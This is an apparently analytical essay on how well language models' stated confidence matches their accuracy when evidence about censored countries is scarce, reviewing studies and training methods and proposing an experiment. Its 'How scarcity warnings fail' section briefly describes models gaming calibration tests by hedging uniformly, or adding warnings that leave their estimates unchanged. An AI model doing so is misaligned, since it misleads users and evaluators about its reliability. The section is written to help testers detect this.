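Suppose a model answers 100 questions with good evidence and 100 with poor evidence. These numbers are invented.

| | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Confidence gap | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Confidence falls by 3 points while accuracy falls by 19, so the gap between them grows by 16 points. Someone who looked only at confidence would see it move in the right direction and might miss how small the change was.

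The gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy can be much larger for countries with censored media than for open ones, even if the model treats both groups the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) explains why by comparing two models that differ only in accuracy. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.88 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong, whatever the country. If it is 83% accurate on open countries, its mean confidence there is 0.83 × 0.88 + 0.17 × 0.80 = 0.87, and the gap is 0.04. If it is 64% accurate on censored ones, its mean confidence there is 0.85, and the gap is 0.21. Users still get overconfident answers about censored countries, but the larger gap doesn't show that the model treats those countries differently.

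The next step is to check whether the questions with poor evidence were simply harder. The tester could do this if they had rated every question as easy or hard in advance.

| Group | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, easy | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Good evidence, hard | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Poor evidence, easy | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
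| Poor evidence, hard | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Hard questions make up 20% of the group with good evidence and 60% of the group with poor evidence. The tester reweights the poor-evidence group to the same mix as the other, 80% easy and 20% hard. Its gap becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the group with good evidence. The difference between the groups falls from 16 points to 6, so the other 10 came from the larger share of hard questions.

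At each level of difficulty, the model's accuracy is 5 points lower on questions with poor evidence, and its confidence is only 1 point higher. The 6-point difference in overconfidence therefore comes mostly from the model failing to lower its confidence when its accuracy fell, and doesn't show that poor evidence inflates its confidence.

If the model gave the same confidence to all the questions in each row, its AUROC would be 0.70 with good evidence and 0.68 with poor evidence. It would rank its answers about equally well in both groups, but its confidence would be much too high in one of them.

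With only 100 questions in each group, chance could also easily move the remaining difference by about 12 points in either direction, which is twice the difference itself. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 4 points. Both figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about a single event usually aren't.

The result can depend on how the tester measures difficulty. Other models' error rates are convenient, but those models may have learned the same false official accounts. Their shared mistakes would then count as difficulty, and matching questions by difficulty would remove some of the effect of censorship. Human ratings avoid this problem, but questions that people find hard may be easy for a model. Since poor evidence is one reason a question is hard, the tester should report the gap before and after matching.

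### Studies of difficulty and language

Overconfidence grows with difficulty, even on questions unrelated to the press. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models. They asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables.

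| Allowed error | Mean stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest version and underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but by less than their accuracy did. Michael and colleagues suggest that this happens because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds only partly to difficulty. If questions about closed countries are harder, this partial response alone would make the confidence gap larger there.

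Rathi and colleagues found that models were more overconfident outside English. When GPT-4o worded an answer with strong confidence, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of the difference may come from accuracy, since GPT-4o got 81% of all questions right in English and 76% in Mandarin. The study covered five widely used languages and general exam questions, so it can't show how a model words an uncertain answer about a censored event.

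Grimbly's November 2026 study of African languages shows how much the method of matching matters. It tested seven open-weight models on 500 exam questions in each language. Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones far better in English (AUROC 0.82) than in the African languages (0.60). The models were also only half as accurate in the African languages as in English, so Grimbly made two further comparisons, using the errors of up to 5,226 other models to measure how hard each English question was.

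One comparison used only the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy was as low as in the African languages. The difference in AUROC almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on these English questions. Calibration error was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English across all the questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions.

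The other comparison matched questions by difficulty in English instead of by accuracy. Between 54% and 91% of the difference in AUROC remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and how Grimbly weighted the questions. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the remaining difference could reflect weaker confidence signals or questions that were harder for the models in those languages.

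A study of press freedom could have the same ambiguity, and a tester who reported only one kind of matching could reach either conclusion, depending on which kind they chose. Grimbly recommends reporting both the raw and the adjusted difference, and naming the questions and difficulty measure used for the adjustment. The study itself can't settle anything about censored media, because its questions were translated from English exams and it compared languages rather than countries.

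*Truth in Contrast* (2026) points to a similar weakness in languages with less text. It found weak discrimination with every method tested, including a new one that improved calibration.

### Forecasts for 22 conflict zones

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) comes closer to testing whether stated confidence follows the evidence by comparing countries with very unequal news coverage. For each of 22 countries, the study divided the number of English-language news articles about the country by the number of conflict events recorded there. The ratio ranged from 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, which Nemkova reports as a 224-fold difference.

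Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level during a 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The test had 660 cases.

- For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases. One happened in 53 of them, so Llama was right 25% of the time.
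- For the four with the most coverage, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases. It missed all five that happened but was right 96% of the time.

Nemkova concludes that the language models put countries into categories instead of forecasting, and their uniform answers support that description. A simple statistical model achieved an F1 score of 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that were predicted.) The comparison was uneven because the statistical model had detailed data on recent deaths, which the language models lacked. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.168 when Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, though these still contained less information than the statistical model had.

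The models answered only yes or no, so the study doesn't show how confident they were. Llama might have given each escalation it predicted a 51% chance or a 99% chance. Only 25% of them happened, so 99% would have been far more overconfident.

The amount of coverage is also a poor measure of press freedom here. The four countries with the most coverage were Israel, Belarus, Iran and Poland. Belarus and Iran censor their media heavily, while Poland's press is much freer. Foreign media can write a great deal about a country whose own journalists can't report freely. A tester would have to regroup the countries by press freedom, or score the evidence for each case, before using these forecasts.

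### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to relate models' stated confidence about events to press freedom. Loaiza and colleagues used RSF's index for 180 countries, but they asked models to rate the press itself and did not measure confidence in answers about events.

Several studies measure accuracy by country or region but not confidence. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested fact-checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. That division mixes differences in wealth, language and coverage, and it groups free and censored countries together.

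*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested five models on contested historical events. The share of non-factual answers was 38.4% for Guinea, 17.8% for China, 15.6% for Japan, and 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union. It was 52.7% for Iran, but that figure came from a single event. China and Japan had similar rates despite very different press freedom scores. The choice of events could explain much of the variation between countries, so the figures neither establish nor rule out a link with press freedom.

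*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) asked models to classify conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon, then adjusted the models' probabilities to improve their calibration. The adjustment reduced error by an average of 17% for Nigeria and 27% for Cameroon, which suggests that the original probabilities were worse for Cameroon. But two countries are too few to tell whether press freedom, language or the amount of data explains the difference. Classifying an event is also a different task from recalling whether it happened.

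The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* covers 15 countries with different levels of press freedom. It assesses eight chatbots' answers for neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone, but does not test whether the chatbots' confidence matches their accuracy.

The table below compares what the closest studies measured.

| Study | Confidence | Events | Countries compared | Press freedom |
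|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | No | None | No |
| Rathi and colleagues | Yes, in wording | No | None, five languages | No |
| Grimbly | Yes | No | None, 17 languages | No |
| *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* | Yes | Yes, classification | 2 | No |
| Nemkova | No | Yes, forecasts | 22 | No |
| Loaiza and colleagues | No | No | 180 | Yes |
| Media and Journalism Research Center | No | Some sensitive topics | 15 | A range of levels |

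Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking models for probabilities instead of yes or no on Nemkova's 660 cases, which already have known outcomes. This would show whether overconfidence varies across the 22 countries. The outcomes come from a conflict database that can miss deaths where reporters have no access, so researchers would need to check them against other sources. Forecasts can't replace questions about past events, because a forecast is uncertain even when the press is free.

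## Getting a model to say that evidence is scarce

Suppose someone asks a chatbot on 7 September 2026, twelve days after the flood, how many people it killed in Tibet. One possible answer repeats the official account:

> The flood killed 43 people in Tibet. I am 90% sure.

A better answer uses the same documents:

> China's government reports 43 dead and more than 500 missing. A resident told Radio Free Asia that 26 people died in the village of Risur alone. The other reports I found all repeat the official figures. Outsiders could not check either account, since foreign journalists could enter only on an official tour. I am 95% sure that at least 43 people died and 85% sure that the toll is between 43 and 600. More searching probably won't narrow this range until outsiders get access.

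The lower end of the range is the toll the government admitted. The upper end is the sum of the official dead and missing, rounded up. The model leaves a 10% chance of a higher toll in case the government left people off its list of the missing. A tester can check each part of this answer against the documents: who claimed what, how many independent origins the claims had, what nobody could check, and whether the range is defensible.

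Most questions about closed countries don't need such a long answer. For the date of a party congress, "according to Xinhua" is enough.

Developers can try to get answers like the second one in several ways, from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining a model from scratch.

### Asking for sources in the prompt

The easiest method is to instruct the model to list the sources, group those that share an origin, and only then answer. This doesn't require training the model, and any chatbot user can try it. But a model may ignore the instruction, or follow it when it shouldn't.

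*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested the instruction to count each source once. Each of its 2,976 small, invented problems had a hidden yes-or-no fact and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The dependence between reports from the same source ranged from 0, where they erred independently, to 1, where they were copies. The prompt gave the model these numbers, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability a perfect reasoner would state.

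Suppose the prior is 50% and all six reports say yes. If they are independent, the right answer is 98%. If each source's three reports are copies, there are only two independent reports, and the right answer is 78%. A model that counts each source once gives 78% in both cases, which is correct for copies but much too low for independent reports. When the reports are partly dependent, three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to 1.7 independent reports at a dependence of 0.3 and 1.3 at a dependence of 0.6.

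Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the reports were independent, this raised their mean squared error by 0.044 (a typical error of about 21 percentage points), because their original answers had been nearly exact. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by 0.030 with independent reports and reduced it by 0.030 with copies. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 problems with independent reports, yet its answers improved slightly. Whether a model follows an instruction therefore shows little about whether its answers become more accurate, so developers should measure accuracy directly. News is also harder than these problems, because nobody tells the model how much two articles actually depend on each other.

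In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news-style reports about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. When three identical reprints replaced a single report, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of false claims, up from 6%, and phi4 accepted 90%, up from 21%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

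Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. Without the note, it accepted 76% of the false claims when it saw three reprints. With the note, it accepted none, but it also rejected every true claim about the invented people, even though it had accepted 64% of false claims from a single unlabelled report. It treated the note as a warning that the story was false, but the note only meant that the three reports should count as one. When "Unsure" was an option, it chose that for every claim with the note, which is much closer to what a reader needs. A prompt about scarce evidence should therefore allow an answer such as "Unsure".

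### Merging copies and labelling sources

A search system can also remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues wrote a program that compares runs of five words, as in the search for copied Chinese state text described earlier. It links articles from different outlets that share enough of these runs into groups the researchers call chains. In 200,000 English news articles, it linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. The search system then passes only the earliest report in each chain to the model.

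When copied reports were merged in a simulated news stream, the share of copied false claims that four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. For the Tibetan flood, merging would reduce the fifty official reports to one, alongside the one from RFA.

The program linked 92% of reprints that had lost their first line, agency credit and last few paragraphs, but none of the 200 articles that language models had reworded. For those, Metales and colleagues counted the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article that were missing from the earlier one. A reworded copy adds few, while a reporter who went to the scene usually adds several. This second test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked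 a shared source, because journalists usually add details.

Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from about 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites when both tests were run on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. It fell only to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

A fixed rule, such as believing any claim with two separate chains of sourcing, works badly. If the program misses 8% of copies, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten, and each missed copy counts as a new source. The rule also rejects every true claim with only one source, and in a closed country a single witness may be the only independent source.

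Merging can't detect outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other. Metales and colleagues call this collusion and leave it unsolved. State newspapers that send their own reporters but follow the same censor's instructions would look like independent sources, so the model also needs information about who controls each outlet.

A label can show who controls a source or whether it repeats another one, such as "Xinhua, state-controlled" or "regional newspaper, reprints document 1". *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI systems' news answers, flags outlets whose editorial independence a state has compromised. It doesn't flag official records on government websites or independent broadcasters that a state funds. People can apply labels like these fairly consistently. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, two experts who judged source quality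 separately had agreement scores of 0.83 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Labels must come from the search system, because a web page can describe itself any way its owner likes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. Wrong labels also do harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim backed by three differently worded reports, but only 36% of them when a note labeled the reports as rewrites of one story.

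Some systems use source types to change which documents the model sees. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of good results in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. Choosing weights for a closed country is harder. A high weight for government sources would push the official toll to the top, while a low one might drop it from the results, and the model would lose a minimum for the true toll. Labels avoid that choice because they leave both the official and unofficial accounts in the results.

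### Training a model to judge its evidence

Prompts and labels help only if the model can already use them. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to estimate, before answering, whether the evidence provided was enough. They released their three-step method, SuffiCE, in October 2026.

1. Take one question and make several versions of it, each with a different part of the evidence.
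2. Have the model answer each version ten times and record the share of right answers, s.
3. Ask the model to choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information), and train it so that the probability it gives A, relative to S, matches s.

If c is that probability, the training minimises this loss:

loss = −s × log(c) − (1 − s) × log(1 − c)

When a model gets 30% of its answers right, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.61, while stating 0.9 gives a loss of 1.64. The loss is lowest when confidence equals the success rate, so training rewards neither overconfidence nor excessive caution.

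Li, Shung and Stadie tested four models on two sets of medical cases and one set of questions that required combining three Wikipedia paragraphs. The training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. It also produced Brier scores 5% to 28% lower than a simple rescaling of the original confidence did.

On some of the Wikipedia questions, the first two paragraphs are useless without the third. Given only those two, one model answered correctly 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards. Before training, the model became more confident with each relevant paragraph, even when the paragraph didn't help settle the answer. This would be especially harmful with state media, where ten more articles may add no new information.

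A model trained on one kind of question may still be miscalibrated on another. After training on one medical set, a model ranked its answers on the other set better than before, but its average confidence stayed close to its success rate on the training set. This made it overconfident in one direction of transfer and too cautious in the other, where its Brier score rose from 0.124 to 0.167. A model trained on well-documented events could therefore learn to tell strong evidence from weak and still be far too confident about a closed country.

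SuffiCE also assumes that a model without enough evidence should look for more. But a model that keeps searching for the toll in Tibet will mostly find more copies of the same reports. A version for censored events would need a third choice, such as "no better evidence is available".

### Fine-tuning against repetition

Schuster and colleagues tackled repetition directly by fine-tuning, or further training, Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They kept a frozen copy of the original as the teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two conflicting tables, but one prompt repeated one of the tables.

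The loss has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.2, measures how far the student's answer probabilities differ from the teacher's when nothing is repeated, so that the student keeps its existing source preferences. The second, with a weight of 0.8, measures how far the student's probabilities with a repeated table differ from the teacher's without the repetition. The student therefore learns to answer as if it had seen each table once.

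The training used newspapers and named individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media accounts with different invented people and places. The test also included a prompt about credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government without repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
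| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first row and 78.3% in the second. In the first row, the model kept 72.5% of its preference for government sources.

Keeping that preference can also do harm. The student learns from the teacher's ranking of sources, so if the teacher trusts every government agency, the student will too. In the second row, the preference for government nearly tripled. In a closed country, such a model would no longer believe the official toll merely because fifty newspapers had printed it, but it might still believe the toll because a ministry had issued it. Schuster and colleagues also caution that copies in real search results are harder to recognise than repeated tables, and that their method may not work on them.

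### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program rewards only right answers, the model does best by always guessing and loses nothing by sounding certain. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the model gets the best expected score by giving honest probabilities.

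If a model has an even chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for stating 50%. Over many questions, training pushes the stated confidence towards the true success rate. *Rewarding Doubt* describes one such method, which trains a model to state a confidence from 0 to 10 after it has answered. The questions come without documents, so the method does not train the model to adjust its confidence to the evidence.

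An answer key that contains false official tolls would distort a test, and rewarding a model for matching it in training would teach the model to trust the government. Developers should therefore reward models only on events whose facts later came out, or on careful estimates of how likely a claim is to be true.

For death tolls, the program could score several questions at once, such as whether more than 50, 100 or 500 people died. This would reward a model for giving a sensible range. But the scoring rule doesn't reward explanations, so a model could lower its confidence without giving a reason. The developer needs a second reward for correctly naming the sources and their origins.

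### Filtering the training text

The most expensive method is to filter the text before training a model on it. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on text in 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that the training took about 1.5 million hours of graphics processor time, so repeating it to try a different filter would cost a lot.

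Tilde first filtered out websites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network, outlets under EU sanctions and domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. It then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 groups by the words that tended to occur together, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second stage removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

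Bergmanis and colleagues cite Russian law as their reason for treating Russian text differently. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, so Russian text about the war overrepresents the state's view. The researchers believe that no earlier developer had filtered training text this way.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already considered plausible. A model that learned a government's version of an event during training may therefore accept it more readily when a search returns it, which is another reason to filter search results.

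Nobody knows how well Tilde's filter worked, because the company did not train an unfiltered version for comparison or test the model for political bias. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed useful social and cultural detail. Because the second stage deleted whole subjects, it probably also removed Russian-language articles that criticised the war, which are among the most important documents for a model to describe the war accurately in Russian.

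Even a perfect filter can't supply missing reports. Suppose a region's record of an army operation consists of 1,000 copies of an official denial and one witness's account. Filtering out the denials leaves the witness's account, which may help. But if police had frightened the witness into silence, filtering would leave nothing, and the model would have to answer from what it knows about armies elsewhere.

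Restricting retrieval to trusted sites has the same weakness. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a service can trust the sources it has chosen, but those sources can't cover every question.

State media reports are also useful if a model can identify them as state media. For the Tibetan flood, they supplied the minimum toll and the number of missing people, without which the second answer at the start of this section would have no range. Readers also ask what a government claims, and a model can't compare a claim with other evidence if the claim wasn't in its training data. A developer could keep one copy of each dispatch, with the outlet's name and a label in the text, and delete the reprints. That would reduce repetition and keep the information, though the developer would have to check whether the trained model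 still connects the claim with the label.

### An experiment on censored events

None of these studies tested whether its method improves answers about censored events. Tilde came closest, since it filtered real text from a censored country, but it didn't measure the effect.

| Method | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Instruction to count sources once | Invented yes-or-no problems |
| Merging copies | Claims about invented people, and claims inserted into real English news |
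| Weighting sources in search | Health documents |
| Judging whether evidence suffices | Medical cases and Wikipedia questions |
| Fine-tuning against repetition | Conflicts about invented people, places and organisations |
| Filtering training text | Russian web text, with no measure of the effect on answers |

SuffiCE is worth testing because it trains a model's confidence to change with the evidence. The experiment might use 40 countries with 25 events each.

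1. Choose events that happened after the model's training cutoff and whose facts have since come out, including official accounts that proved true and ones that proved false.
2. Put 20 countries in a training group and 20 in a held-out group, with a similar mix of press freedom, wealth and languages in each.
3. For each event, build several sets of ten documents. One set might contain an official statement and nine reprints. Another might replace one reprint with an independent witness's account, and a third might contain three independent investigations.
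4. Train the model on the first 20 countries, with the extra choice "no better evidence is available".
5. Use five of the held-out countries to correct its average level of confidence, and test it on the other 15.

Every set has ten documents, a precaution Li, Shung and Stadie also took, so the model can't use the number of documents as a clue. Holding out whole countries stops the model from succeeding by learning to give, say, 60% confidence on questions about China and 90% on questions about Norway. The fifth step is there because Li, Shung and Stadie's transfer test suggests that the ranking of answers will carry over to new countries better than the level of confidence.

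If all ten documents about an event repeat one official toll, the model will probably give that toll in all ten of its answers, and its success rate for that event will be either 0% or 100%. Asking more times about the same event doesn't help. The model can learn how far to trust such a set of documents only by seeing many events, so the number of events matters more than the number of answers per event. Because the test has a fixed mix of true and false accounts, the tester also has to correct the success rates for how often official accounts are true outside the test.

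If the training works, the model's confidence should stay about the same when the tester adds reprints, but it should change when a witness's account replaces a reprint. In the held-out countries, the confidence gap should be close to zero at every level of evidence. Twenty-five settled events may be hard to find in the most closed countries, where the test matters most.

### How scarcity warnings fail

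A model that says evidence is scarce can still be wrong in several ways, some of which raise its score on a poorly designed test.

**Hedging on everything.** A model may learn to play it safe by giving every answer the same middling confidence, which can bring its calibration error to zero, as it did for model B in the first section. Something similar can happen by accident. *Truth in Contrast* reports a new confidence measure with a calibration error of only 0.06 in Hindi and Thai, compared with 0.16 in English. Yet its AUROC was 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai, compared with 0.78 in English, so it looked best calibrated where it was worst at separating true statements from false ones. Besides measuring discrimination, testers should include easy questions about closed countries, such as who the president is, and count any warning in the answers as an error.

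**A flat discount for a country's name.** Suppose a test has equal numbers of routine questions about a country and questions about killings by its soldiers, and a model gets 90% of the first kind right and 30% of the second. If its confidence is 60% on every answer, the confidence gap is zero. But each answer is 30 points away from the right confidence, which adds 0.09 to the Brier score. Li, Shung and Stadie prove a similar result for versions of one question with different evidence. They show that a confidence that never changes can't remove this part of the error, however well it matches the average. A tester can detect a flat discount by keeping the country the same and changing the evidence. If the model reads an invented report about China in which foreign reporters travelled freely and interviewed thirty witnesses, its confidence should rise.

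A model that has learned to distrust a government may also reject its true statements, including admissions, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims along with false ones. To check for this, evaluators can report how many confirmed official statements the model rejects, separately from how many false ones it rejects.

A model may also come to favour opposition sources and accept whatever exiles or rival governments say. To test for this, the tester needs opposition claims that proved false as well as ones that proved true. The tester can also swap the speakers in an invented report, so that the exile group makes the statement the ministry made before. The model's confidence should change only as far as the speaker's access to information and motives justify.

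One score can detect both blanket disbelief and blanket trust. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) told models that their answers were wrong and suggested others. Their score was the share of wrong answers that a model corrected after a right suggestion, minus the share of right answers that it abandoned after a wrong one. GPT-4o corrected 79.9% and abandoned 8.3%, for a score of 71.6 points. SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, right or wrong, and scored zero. A tester could similarly take the share of true official statements that a model accepts, subtract the share of false ones it accepts, and repeat this for opposition statements. A model that accepts every statement or rejects every statement would score zero on both.

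**Warnings that don't change the answer.** A model might write that outsiders couldn't verify a toll and still give it 95% confidence. Shao and colleagues cite two studies in which models recognised signs that sources were related or unreliable but didn't necessarily use them. A tester can detect this by asking the same question with two sets of documents, one that traces back to a single source and one that draws on three independent sources. If the model adds a warning to the first answer but gives the same number and confidence in both, the warning hasn't affected its estimate. Another check is to ask for the toll in a single table cell, which leaves no room for a written warning. A model that has taken the evidence into account will give a range or write "at least 43".

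### Whether the labels are political

Critics object that press freedom rankings reflect the politics of the people who make them. RSF's index, for example, depends mostly on experts' opinions. Ratings of individual outlets have similar problems. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which compares models' trust in news outlets with a widely used credibility rating, concedes that the rating is contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who trained a model to trust countries' media according to such a ranking would build the rankers' judgements into the model, and would probably also teach it to discount every report from a low-ranked country equally.

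*NewsBench* classes Al Jazeera, RT and Xinhua as state-controlled but exempts the BBC and NPR. Many journalists would dispute putting Al Jazeera in that group, and a yes-or-no label gives readers no way to judge who is right.

The best reply is that a model doesn't need a ranking to describe evidence. It can state facts that people with different politics could check, such as who owns an outlet, who appoints its board, who pays most of its budget, whether reporters could enter an area and whether an article names its witness. A reader can reject RSF's view of China and still agree that foreign journalists reached the flood zone only on an official tour. *MEDIAREF* (2026) studied background checks on media outlets written by language models and found that the more specific and informative checks also tended to be easier to verify. One check suggested that an outlet might lean to the right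 without specifying which right-wing views the outlet shared, so a reader could hardly test the claim.

Even when labels are based on facts, somebody has to judge which facts to include. A closed government may also hide who owns its newspapers, so facts are scarcest in the countries where they matter most. Developers can reduce the risk of bias by applying the same questions to their own country's outlets, which for American developers include Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and by showing readers the facts behind each label.

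Press freedom rankings are still useful for choosing a varied set of test countries and for checking whether models' errors grow as press freedom falls. But a reader who asks about the flood in Tibet learns more from "no foreign reporter could travel there freely" than from China's score of 13.85.
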